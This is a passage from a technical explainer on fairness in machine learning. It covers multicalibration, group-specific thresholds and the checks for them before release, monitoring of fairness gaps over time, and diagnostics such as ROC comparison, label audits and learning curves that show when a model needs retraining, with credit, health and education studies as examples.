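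*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) repeats the objection that post-processing cannot reach the best accuracy under equalized odds. Its method trains a model to represent people's features in a form suited to post-processing, so that a team can later choose the size of the gap without retraining. This supports retraining once and then using thresholds. But *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* combined in-processing and post-processing on two tabular datasets, and the results generally fell between those of the two methods alone, so doing both is not always better.

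All these studies measure performance on test data. Thresholds that do well there may still fail in use, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) examines this risk in eight evaluations.

### Multicalibration as a weaker condition

Because few applicants share exactly the same features, a team can check whether scores match true probabilities only on average over larger groups, not for every applicant. *Multicalibration* means approximate calibration within every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, as women, people over 60 and first-time borrowers do.

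*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) showed that a score calibrated on each group in a suitable collection can replace the true probability in the argument for thresholds. The collection has to include more than demographic groups. If the alternative to thresholds is to train a fair model of some type, such as a small decision tree, the score must be calibrated among the people whom each possible tree would approve, both overall and within each demographic group. The best thresholds on the score are then about as accurate as the best fair tree.

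This follows from the same swap as before. If the people a tree picks out at a score of 60% repay at a rate of 60%, the lender gains nothing by choosing them over others with that score. The restricted model in Woodworth and colleagues' example is not multicalibrated once the collection includes payment records. It gives everyone in A a score of 95%, which is calibrated within the group, but people in A with clean records repay at a rate of 99.4% and those with blemished records at 67.9%.

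Multicalibration also helps when groups overlap. Ten overlapping groups could form 1,024 combinations, and if each had its own cut-off, many cut-offs would be based on very few people. Globus-Harris and colleagues proved that, for a variety of fairness measures, the best rule needs only ten numbers, one for each group. A person's cut-off then depends on which groups they belong to. Finding the ten numbers takes modest computing and no further outcome data. They tested the method only in a preliminary experiment on census data from Pennsylvania.

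The original way to multicalibrate a finished model is a form of post-processing. An algorithm looks for a group and a range of scores where the average outcome differs from the average score, shifts those scores, and repeats until it finds no more large differences. According to *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), this procedure lowers the model's squared loss but makes the model more complex. So multicalibration need not reduce accuracy in theory, but in practice the algorithm needs data that the team could have used for training, and it can overfit.

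### When multicalibration needs a separate step

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times to find out when they are worth using. They used five tabular, two language and two image datasets, and defined between 10 and 20 overlapping groups in each. Their main measure was the highest calibration error in any group.

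On tabular data, models that were well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated within groups. For neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, a separate post-processing step reduced the worst group's error by at most 0.01 on three of the datasets, including one on credit card default. Models that tend to be badly calibrated, such as support vector machines and naive Bayes, almost always improved by 0.05 or more. But ordinary calibration methods often did nearly as well as the separate step. One example is isotonic regression, which replaces scores with observed outcome rates without reversing the order of any two people.

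US mortgage data was the exception among the tabular datasets. Multicalibration reduced the worst group's error there by 0.03 to 0.07, even for models that are normally well calibrated. Hansen and colleagues think this is because the prediction task is harder and the models start with worse calibration. Neural networks on this dataset also lost about 2% in accuracy, because achieving the lowest calibration error required holding back 40% of the training data.

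The algorithms were more useful for image and language models. The original algorithm improved the worst group's calibration in five of six cases, in one case reducing the error from 0.07 to 0.02. But isotonic regression did better on a language model that detects toxic comments, where it reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.032, compared with 0.043 for the original algorithm.

Evidence from industry is more favourable to a separate post-processing step. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that Meta uses on hundreds of models. A team names the features that matter, such as age and country, and the algorithm finds the badly calibrated groups. It fits small decision trees to the features and the model's current score, updates the score, and repeats until the results on validation data stop improving. If the first round does not help, it leaves the model unchanged.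 In live tests on 27 models, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24.

The two studies do not directly conflict. Tax and colleagues used a newer algorithm and, in those live tests, compared it with one simple calibration method on Meta's own systems. Hansen and colleagues compared older algorithms with several alternatives on public data. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, use Hansen and colleagues' results to question whether explicit multicalibration is worth the training data it uses. They prove that an approach like Meta's can achieve multicalibration if the models it fits in each round, such as trees, are flexible enough. But more flexible models need more data, so this approach does not remove the need for extra data.

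Good calibration within 10 or 20 groups is also not enough for Globus-Harris and colleagues' guarantee, because a retrained model might still find useful differences inside those groups. But checking a base model this way takes little compute. A lender can first apply isotonic regression or Platt scaling, then measure calibration in each important group on fresh data. If any group still has a large calibration error, multicalibrating the score before setting thresholds is worth trying.

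## Checking that a threshold fix worked and keeps working

Thresholds that equalize two groups on the data a team used to choose them may not do so for new applicants, so the team has to test them on fresh cases before release and keep measuring afterwards.

### One method in eight evaluations

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (September 2026), independent researcher Nithin Narla examined how often thresholds pass such a test. Narla applied Fairlearn's threshold method to models for criminal justice, income, law school, consumer and farm lending, health care and education. The study covered 21 cases, from eight evaluations with two or three models each. The main measure was the demographic parity gap between the two groups whose rates differed most.

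| Starting gap | Cases | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The failures in the bottom row are small. One gap rose from 0.018 to 0.019, and the other two, both in farm lending, rose from 0.005 to 0.016 and from 0.009 to 0.031. Four cases are weak evidence that thresholds harm nearly fair models, but there was clearly little to gain.

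The five failures in the top row disappear under one of two checks. Four were in the criminal justice and income data, where tiny groups determined the gap. The criminal justice test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and a group of one has a rate of either 0 or 1. With the thresholds in place, the three models' gaps were 0.714, 0.714 and 0.571. These are five sevenths and four sevenths, so one different decision about an Asian defendant could have moved the gap by 14 percentage points. Narla then dropped groups with fewer than 30 test records, which removed 8 of 1,235 people, and the gap narrowed for all three models. For logistic regression, it fell from 0.385 to 0.187. The same check reversed both failures in the income data.

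The fifth failure was a random forest that predicted students' results. Narla had chosen its thresholds on the model's own training records, which a random forest fits almost perfectly. Its scores look much more certain on those records than on new people, so the thresholds work badly on new people. When Narla held back a quarter of the training data for choosing thresholds, the gap fell from 0.235 to 0.007 instead of rising to 0.363. Holding back data also fixed the problem for a random forest on the health data. Logistic regression and gradient boosting improved less with this method on the same two datasets, perhaps because the thresholds were then chosen from fewer records.

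*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) also supports held-out thresholds. In its tests on synthetic patient data, they narrowed the equalized odds gap in all 48 runs, from 0.51 to 0.22 on average. Group recalibration improved calibration in 33 runs but narrowed the gap in only 19, so a team that checked only calibration would often have mistaken a wider gap for a success.

Narla's study has a single author, and two of its eight evaluations use the same law school data, so it has only seven independent data sources. If that data counts once, the thresholds narrowed 6 of 11 or 7 of 12 large gaps before the checks. A more serious limit is that the thresholds changed two things at once. The base models used a default cut-off, while Fairlearn picked the thresholds with the highest *balanced accuracy* that the fairness constraint allowed. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positive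 cases and the share of negative cases that the model gets right.

### Parity with ten times as many refusals

The second change matters most in the data from Lending Club, an online lender. The models predict default, so a positive prediction is bad for the borrower. Gradient boosting predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes as for those in the highest, although their actual default rate was only 1.44 times as high. The thresholds brought the ratio of predictions to 0.97, which looks like an almost complete success.

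The share of borrowers the model predicted would default rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income band, while the true default rate was 20%. A lender that refused everyone predicted to default would turn away at least ten times as many people as before in each band.

Much of this jump probably comes from the new objective rather than from the fairness constraint. Balanced accuracy gives the 20% who default as much weight as the 80% who repay. For a calibrated score, balanced accuracy is highest when the cut-off equals the base rate, so the model predicts default for anyone whose chance of defaulting is above 20%, instead of above 50%. Narla did not run the new objective without the constraint, which would have separated the two effects.

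Farm lending shows the same problem on a smaller scale. A ratio can move towards 1 simply because both rates have grown. With gradient boosting, the ratio of predicted default rates between partnerships and corporations moved from 0.65 to 1.04, but predicted default rates rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19% for every type of business, against a true rate of 5%. The largest gap between types more than tripled.

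### Six methods on one college's records

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied what an institution can achieve when it controls only a model's outputs. Colleges often buy systems that predict which students will drop out, and the contracts keep the model closed. McConvey and colleagues took 168,550 records of first-semester students at a public college in Ontario and trained their own model to predict who would complete their programme. They then tested six post-processing methods on 42,138 students, treating the model as closed so that no method could inspect or retrain it.

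Advisors at such a college contact the students who the model predicts will fail. A false positive is therefore a struggling student who the model predicts will pass, so advisors don't contact them. Each cell in the table gives the result for domestic students first, then for international students.

| Method | Predicted to succeed | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 76% and 92% | 0.92 and 0.98 | 0.44 and 0.56 |
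| One shared cut-off, tuned for fairness | 79% and 92% | 0.95 and 0.98 | 0.50 and 0.56 |
| A separate score correction for each group | 76% and 92% | 0.92 and 0.98 | 0.44 and 0.56 |
| Reject-option classification | 71% and 92% | 0.88 and 0.98 | 0.38 and 0.58 |
| Reversing predictions with a high "bias score" | 76% and 91% | 0.92 and 0.98 | 0.44 and 0.55 |
| Correcting predictions that depend on group membership | 76% and 96% | 0.92 and 0.99 | 0.44 and 0.77 |
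| Group cut-offs that pass about half of each group | 47% and 44% | 0.63 and 0.50 | 0.16 and 0.09 |

Reject-option classification and the method that corrects group-dependent predictions both favoured international students, who already had the higher rate of predicted success. Both methods require the disadvantaged group to be specified, and McConvey and colleagues assumed that it was the smallest. The smallest group did have the lowest rate of predicted success by age and by gender, but not by residency, where international students are the smaller group. The correction method changed 706 predictions, all for international students. The model then missed 77% of the international students who went on to fail, up from 56%.

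McConvey and colleagues reran both methods with the disadvantaged group defined as the one with the lowest rate of predicted success. This time, reject-option classification narrowed the residency gap from 16 points to 9, but it missed more struggling domestic students. The other method changed nothing because its correction worked only on a minority. McConvey and colleagues acknowledge that a lower rate does not prove disadvantage. Here, a student who is predicted to succeed may not get help, so the college has to decide whom it is trying to protect and from which error.

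The bias-score method appeared to do best for gender. It raised the true positive rates of women and men from 0.97 and 0.93 to almost 1 for both. But it did so by predicting success for nearly everyone, which also raised the false positive rate from 0.56 to 0.84 for women and from 0.41 to 0.73 for men. McConvey and colleagues call this fairness theatre, meaning that the figures on a dashboard converge while the errors people experience persist or get worse.

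Among the age groups, the cut-offs that pass about half of each group caused the biggest changes. The true positive rate fell from 0.94 to 0.63 for students under 25 and from 0.97 to 0.56 for those over 35. Flagging half of an intake of 3,000 would also give each of 15 advisors about 100 students.

None of the methods clearly helped the 42 test students whose gender the college recorded as unknown. The reported rates imply that only 18 of them completed their programmes. Reject-option classification seems to raise their true positive rate from 0.67 to 0.72, but that increase represents only one student.

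These results show the risks of careless use more than they show whether group thresholds work. McConvey and colleagues did not test Hardt and colleagues' equalized-odds thresholds, and they simplified or adapted several of the six methods they did test. The data come from one college, and the replica's predictions may differ from those of the system the college bought.

### Losses in overlapping groups

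A fix can narrow the gaps by race and by sex and still leave women of one race worse off. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, looked for such losses in four prediction tasks built from US census data. Tomar examined groups that combine race and sex in every case where a method had narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one percentage point. Tomar counted a hidden loss when the gap between these smaller groups had grown by at least one point, or when accuracy in the worst-off one had dropped by at least half a point. Equalized-odds thresholds produced a hidden loss in 94.2% of cases.

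This figure is much less alarming beside a baseline. Tomar also compared pairs of models with no fairness method applied, which differed only in their random seed and the sample it drew. When one model had a smaller race or sex gap than the other, it showed a hidden loss 55.0% of the time. Most of the threshold results had also lost too much accuracy for the audit to recommend them. Only 1.7% stayed within one point of the base model's accuracy, and 61.7% of those had a hidden loss (95% confidence interval 53.5% to 70.1%), so the difference from the 55.0% baseline could be chance.

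Tomar, like Narla, chose thresholds for balanced accuracy, while the base model used a default cut-off that suits ordinary accuracy. On average, the worst-off group's accuracy fell by 13.3 points, but its balanced accuracy fell by only 3.2. For example, if 80 of a group's 100 borrowers repay, a model that approves everyone is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 100% for repayers and 0% for defaulters. A cut-off that correctly classifies 70% of repayers and 70% of defaulters scores 70% on both measures. Switching to it lowers accuracy by 10 points and raises balanced accuracy by 20. Much of the 13.3-point loss comes from this kind of shift.

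Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points in the population as a whole, so the remaining loss was not concentrated on the worst-off group. Tomar concludes that the thresholds were levelling down. They also changed which group was worst off. In 73.4% of the cases where the lowest group accuracy fell, a different group came last, compared with 58.4% between pairs of ordinary models.

### Five checks before release

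A team can run all five of these checks without retraining anything.

1. Choose the thresholds on held-out cases and test them on a second held-out set. If the rule includes random decisions, fix the seed. Narla's results from Fairlearn 0.13.0 varied between identical runs until the code passed a seed to the prediction step itself.

2. Set a minimum group size, and report a margin of error for every group above it. For a rate r measured on n people, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). With 30 people and a rate of 0.6, that is ±0.18, so a minimum of 30 removes absurd results but does not make the rest precise. A margin of ±0.05 takes about 370 people. For a true positive rate, n counts only the people who merit the favourable decision. Groups below the minimum need more data, and the report should list them as unmeasured.

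3. Report the decision rate, true positive rate and false positive rate for every group, before and after the fix, beside the group's base rate. The Lending Club result fails this check at once. The number of decisions that changed in each direction also shows whether the fix helped the group that the team had in mind.

4. Repeat the measurements for overlapping groups, with the same minimum size. Data run out quickly here. Only about 12 of the 18 possible combinations of race and sex in Tomar's tests had the 25 records that the audit required.

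5. Compare the fix with doing nothing. One comparison is with the base model's current decisions. Another is with a single shared cut-off chosen for the same objective as the group thresholds, which isolates the effect of the fairness constraint. Repeating the test on several random splits shows how far the gap moves by chance, and if the starting gap is no larger than that, the team should probably leave the model alone.

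The second lender, with the three score bands, would have too little data to measure its gap precisely. Its held-out data contain 600 repayers in group A and 250 in group B. If it uses half to choose thresholds, it has 300 and 125 left for the test. Suppose the true positive rates in the test are 0.85 and 0.80, as expected from its rule with a permitted gap of 0.05. The margin of error on that difference is about ±0.08, so the true gap could be zero or well above the limit. The lender could release the rule on this evidence, but it should not claim that the gap is below 0.05.

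### Monitoring after release

Fairness can change even when nobody touches the thresholds. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, using 1.74 million operations on US veterans over 11 years. Gaps by race and sex changed over time, both in the original models and in versions that the researchers recalibrated whenever overall calibration deteriorated. Those updates sometimes restored fairness and sometimes widened the gaps, so updating a model to maintain its overall performance can undo a fairness fix.

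A lender can calculate its approval rates every day, but it has to wait for outcomes to calculate error rates. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) replays the COMPAS data in the order in which defendants were assessed. COMPAS predicts reoffending within two years, so nobody can confirm a false positive until two years have passed. Once outcomes began to arrive, the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants became clear in less than a month. Until outcomes are known, approval rates can give an early warning, but they can't show whether error rates are equal.

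Lenders also never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, so they cannot calculate a true positive rate from their own loans. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) addresses a similar problem in medicine, where a prediction changes the treatment and therefore the outcome doctors observe. One remedy there is to run a preliminary study that estimates each case's chance of being observed, then weight each observed case by the inverse of that chance. A lender could do the same if it approved a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Without such a sample, it can still track how many approved borrowers repay in each group.

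Any of these figures can feed a *cumulative-sum alarm*, which adds up small excesses until they amount to a clear signal. Let g be the gap in the current period, m the largest gap the team accepts, and k a slack that absorbs small fluctuations. The running sum S starts at zero, and each period updates it:

S_new = max(0, S_old + g − m − k)

The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit h. Narla used m = 0.1, k = 0.01 and h = 0.1. With those settings, six months of invented figures would look like this:

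| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Running sum | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

No single month stands out, but the alarm goes off in month 6. Narla tested the alarm on a simulated decline in which each model's gap drifted 60% of the way back to its starting value. Nine of the 21 models set it off within two steps of release, because the thresholds had never brought their gaps below 0.1. Another five set it off seven or eight steps into the decline, and seven never did. Narla fixed the size of each decline in advance, so the test doesn't show how often real systems drift.

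An alarm on the gap will miss a decline that affects both groups equally. In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) instead apply the method to a rate itself, such as the share of cancers that a model detects. They compare the rate in each batch of mammograms with its normal average, add up rises and falls separately, and set the limit at four standard deviations. A lender could run one such alarm for each group alongside the alarm on the gap.

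The slack and the limit determine how often the alarm is wrong. The textbook extract *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the usual advice, which is to set the slack at half the shift the team wants to detect quickly. For a shift of one standard deviation, the slack is half a standard deviation, and a limit of five standard deviations then gives a false alarm about once in 465 periods. Roy and colleagues had far more false alarms in their 48 simulated runs, which tracked the equalized odds gap in batches of 1,200 patients.

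| Limit, in standard deviations | Shifts detected, out of 48 | Average delay, in batches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.5 | 59 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.5 | 27 |
| 8 | 38 | 2.9 | 11 |

Part of the reason is probably that their slack was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The results also varied more between simulated populations than the table shows. At a limit of six, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three random seeds that generated the patients, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. A lender should therefore set the limit using a stable period of its own data, and set it again when its customers change. Tools such as *FairMon* (2026) plot fairness measures over time and make violations visible, so the lender does not need to build the charts from scratch.

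### When to refit the thresholds

An alarm should start an investigation before anyone changes a threshold. The team first checks for data errors and groups too small to measure. If the gap persists on fresh outcomes, the team chooses new thresholds on recent held-out cases, repeats the release checks and resets the running sum to zero.

The team should refit the cut-offs whenever someone retrains, recalibrates or replaces the base model, even without an alarm, because old cut-offs do not carry over to new scores. This includes any change the provider makes to a hosted language model. The team should also check early if one group's approval rate or the mix of applicants changes suddenly, even if the outcomes are not in yet.

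If refitting on recent data yields no thresholds that meet both the minimum true positive rate and the maximum false positive rate, the team has to examine the model itself.

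## Tests that show a model must be retrained

A rule that uses only the score and the group cannot move a group above the upper edge of that group's ROC curve, because the rule's inputs are identical for people in the same group with the same score.

This limit affects the second lender, the one with three score bands. Under exact equalized odds, thresholds gave it an accuracy of only 71.3%, because both groups had to operate at (0.40, 0.80) on B's lower curve. If new information, such as rent payments, raised B's curve to match A's, both groups could operate at (0.40, 0.90) and accuracy would be 77.0%. The lender would approve 225 of B's 250 repayers instead of 200, without the 75 extra bad loans that a lower cut-off would add.

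A team can use five tests to find out whether it has this kind of problem and what would fix it. Only the learning-curve test involves training models.

### Compare calibration by group

The team sorts held-out cases into score bands and, for each group, compares the average score in each band with the share of people who turned out positive. The lender's model gives average scores of 88%, 59% and 22% in its three bands. In group A, 90%, 60% and 20% of the people in those bands repaid, so the scores are about right. In group B, 80%, 57% and 25% repaid. The largest error is in group B's high band, where the average score is 8 points too high, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

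If a model fails only this test, group recalibration is enough and the team does not need to retrain it. Here, recalibration would lower the score of B's high band to 80%.

The team should fit the calibration correction separately for each group. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* describes models that ranked patients about equally well in every group it examined. Applying a single Platt scaling to all patients improved overall calibration but widened the calibration gaps between groups.

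### Compare ROC curves by group

Next, the team draws each group's ROC curve and measures the area under it, the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than guessing. The lender's AUC is 0.825 in group A and 0.740 in group B. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.04 to 0.13, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

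If the curves coincide but the error rates at the shared cut-off differ, one group's scores are shifted up or down relative to the other's. Hardt and colleagues call such curves matching ROC curves, and one fixed cut-off per group then achieves equalized odds without random decisions. If one curve is clearly lower, as B's is, the model needs to rank that group better. The team should also compare the curves near the cut-offs it might use, because two curves can cross and still have the same area under them.

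*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for 117 models that detect findings such as pneumonia in chest X-rays. Each model used one threshold for all patients. At each of the two hospitals that had recorded patients' race, no model showed a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups. False positive rates did differ significantly, in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed findings, as expected if their scores were shifted.

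Changing the training data did not help with these gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers for a classifier to use. The median gap in false positive rates was 0.096 with encoders trained on racially balanced data and 0.089 with those trained on the original mix. They did not retrain any complete model or test whether group thresholds would close the gaps, but a team that sees this pattern has good reason to try thresholds first.

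For age, however, the AUC within hospitals differed significantly between groups in 64 of the 117 models. Changing thresholds cannot fix a gap in how well a model ranks people, so those models would need better information or better training.

The study also shows how easily this test can mislead:

- **Mixed sites.** When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from all the hospitals, 40 models had a significant racial difference in AUC. Within either hospital, none did. The groups came from the hospitals in different proportions, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races.
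- **Repeated records.** Many patients had several X-rays. When the researchers shuffled race labels at random, a test that treated every image as independent still found a difference in false positive rates 52% of the time. Resampling whole patients brought this down to 5%. A lender with several loans per customer should resample customers.
- **Small samples.** At one hospital, the median racial difference in AUC was 0.060, but a typical test needed about 0.082 to detect one. The lack of a significant result therefore does not show that the groups were equal.

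A team should report the smallest gap its test could have detected. Woodworth and colleagues showed that halving a gap in error rates quadruples the sample needed to guarantee detecting it. The required sample also depends on the rarest combination of group and outcome, so if a test has too few defaulters from group B, adding people from group A helps little. In Roy and colleagues' synthetic patient data, whether they found a significant gap depended less on its size than on how it compared with the smallest gap they could detect.

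Some audits set limits on the gaps between groups in advance. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) allowed a gap of 0.05 in AUC and 0.10 in the share of readmissions missed. Its model's largest gaps were 0.030 and 0.034, so the paper applied no correction. The lender's AUC gap of 0.085 would exceed the AUC limit. But a model can stay within such limits and still need retraining because it predicts poorly for every group. The hospital model's overall AUC was only 0.689, and it missed nearly 39% of readmissions among both Black and white patients.

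Gaps also remained after mitigation in other medical studies. In *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026), several fairness methods left the AUC gap unchanged or widened it. One method brought the gap close to zero, but partly by worsening performance for the group that the model had served best.

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* tested thresholds on four models that predict whether patients will stop treatment for opioid addiction early. Thresholds cut the gap in false positive rates between Black and white patients to about 3 points or less in three models, but left a gap of 19.9 points in the fourth, a neural network. Retraining that network on reweighted data left a gap of 4.3 points. The ROC limit cannot explain why retraining did better, because some pair of thresholds, one for each group, can always equalize false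 positive rates when no other rate has to match. Before deciding to retrain because of a result like this, a team should check that it chose its thresholds on enough held-out cases.

### Audit the label

The calibration and ROC tests both use the recorded outcome as the ground truth. If that outcome is a poor stand-in for what the decision should depend on, a model can pass both tests and still be badly biased.

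*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known example. It examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients for "high-risk care management", which offers extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million people a year. The study used the scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme.

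At that percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs over the next year, about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

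In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a real model would have to predict. When the researchers trained new models, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% if the model predicted total cost, 21.0% if it predicted avoidable cost and 26.7% if it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

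The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then developed a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the patients, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

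Equalizing error rates against the old label would not have achieved this. Let q be the share of people with high needs whom the label marks as high-cost. Suppose a model flags high-cost patients at a rate TPR and everyone else at a rate FPR, equally in both groups, and has no other information about need. The share of people with high needs whom it actually flags is then

q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR

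Suppose q, the share of high-need patients with a positive label, is 80% for white patients and 50% for Black patients, and the model has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% for both groups. The model satisfies equalized odds on the label, but it flags 66% of high-need white patients and only 45% of high-need Black patients. The gap equals the difference in q multiplied by (TPR − FPR), so it grows as the model predicts the wrong label more accurately.

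To audit a label, a team first writes down what the decision is meant to depend on. It then finds a second measure of this that does not share the label's weakness, even if only for a sample, and compares the groups at the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues used diagnoses and laboratory results. A lender that counts a loan as defaulted when it goes to collections might check missed payments, in case its staff send borrowers in group B to collections sooner. If the groups differ on the second measure at the same score, the team needs to train a model on a better label. In the Obermeyer case, thresholds chosen with the better measure could move places in the care program between groups, but within each group the old score would still rank expensive patients ahead of sick ones.

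A team can easily miss this problem if it takes the target as given. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) argues that audits should record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and why the proxy represents the real goal. Automated diagnosis is not a safe substitute. Roy and colleagues tested a tool meant to tell whether a gap comes from inputs that stand in for group membership or from unreliable labels. It was right in all 144 controlled cases, but when they gave it the wrong inputs to examine, it identified none of the 48 gaps that came from the model and gave no warning that it had failed.

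### Draw learning curves by group

If the label is sound but one group's ROC curve is low, the team needs to find out why. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

*Noise* is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features. *Bias*, in this statistical sense, is the extra error from a type of model that cannot fit the group's pattern. *Variance* is the extra error from learning on one limited sample. The gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in these parts. (For yes-or-no predictions, noise and variance are weighted averages, because an error of one kind can cancel another.)

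A difference in bias between the groups calls for a more flexible model, a difference in variance for more training cases, and a difference in noise for new features. Chen and colleagues proved that if the groups differ in noise, a model without new information can close the gap only by adding bias or variance, which means making extra errors. The lender's lottery added such errors in group A.

The team can separate these causes by training the model on samples of increasing size and measuring each group's error on held-out cases. It repeats each size many times and averages the results. The averages usually follow a curve of the form

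error(n) = a × n^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of training cases from the group, and a and b describe how quickly the error falls. The floor, c, is the error that would remain with unlimited data, so it includes the noise and any bias that more data cannot remove.

Suppose the lender trained its model on 8,100 people from group A and 900 from group B, and fits this curve for B, with invented numbers:

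error(n) = 0.9 × n^(−0.5) + 0.27

| Training cases from B | 100 | 400 | 900 | 3,600 | 8,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate in B | 36% | 31.5% | 30% | 28.5% | 28% |

The last two columns are projections. At the original cut-off, the error rate is 30% in B and 22% in A, a gap of 8 points. Collecting as many cases from B as from A would remove only 2 of those points. To see whether a better model could reduce the other 6, the lender can train a more flexible one, such as gradient boosting, on the features it already has. If B's error falls, the old model wasn't using all the useful information in those features, like the classifier in Woodworth and colleagues' example that didn't use payment records. If it doesn't fall, the lender probably needs new features. The floor is hard to estimate from small samples, so the projections only roughly indicate how much data is worth buying. A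 team concerned mainly with the true positive rate should draw the curve for that rate instead.

Chen and colleagues tried this on the Adult census data, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. They projected that with unlimited data, the gap would be about 0.04 in false negative rates and 0.08 in false positive rates. The false positive gap was already 0.08 with the full training set, so more data of the same kind is unlikely to reduce it.

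Chen and colleagues also looked for the groups where the gap was largest. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-income women but only 16% of high-income men. In all other occupations, it missed 54% and 46%. They suggest that finer job categories might help for executives and managers. In a model predicting deaths in intensive care, error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. A hospital could use a result like this to decide whose records to improve first.

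In consumer credit, the main problem appears to be the data. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found from the credit records of 50 million Americans that a widely used credit score had a 7% to 9% lower AUC for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. They trained separate models for each group and gave disadvantaged groups more weight in training, using both simple and advanced models with hundreds of features. Neither change meaningfully reduced the difference. About half of the difference came from the contents of the credit files, such as few past loans or a short history. In their model of the US mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for all groups would cut the gaps in approval rates by about half.

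A lender in this position could spend months retraining on the same credit files and gain almost nothing. It would do better to look for other evidence that people pay their bills. The problem can also perpetuate itself, because people who cannot get credit do not build the records that would help them get it later.

Wang, Gao and He (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, similarly distinguish unfairness that comes from developers' choices from unfairness inherent in the data. They found that the best fairness methods already removed most of the first kind on standard tabular datasets, but had much more room for improvement when the data had missing values, as real credit and medical files often do.

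### Ask whether there is a single decision to adjust

Thresholds can be used only when a model produces a score and a decision depends on that score, and some models produce no such score. Cruz and Hardt see it as an advantage that one implementation works with any model that does. The input can be anything, including an image, as the chest X-ray models show.

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents something, such as a person's CV, so that other systems can search, compare or classify it. It has no favourable or unfavourable value, so a team cannot set a threshold on the embedding itself. The team can set thresholds in each system that uses the embedding, but must do so again for every new use. If the embedding has lost information about one group, those systems cannot recover it from the embedding.

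Thresholds also cannot restore facts missing from generated text. Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarize loan applications for its staff, and the summaries leave out a steady job more often for applicants from group B. The bank could measure the omissions, but to address them it would have to change the model, its instructions or the way staff use the summaries. If the same model instead returned a probability that the applicant will repay, the bank could set thresholds on that probability.

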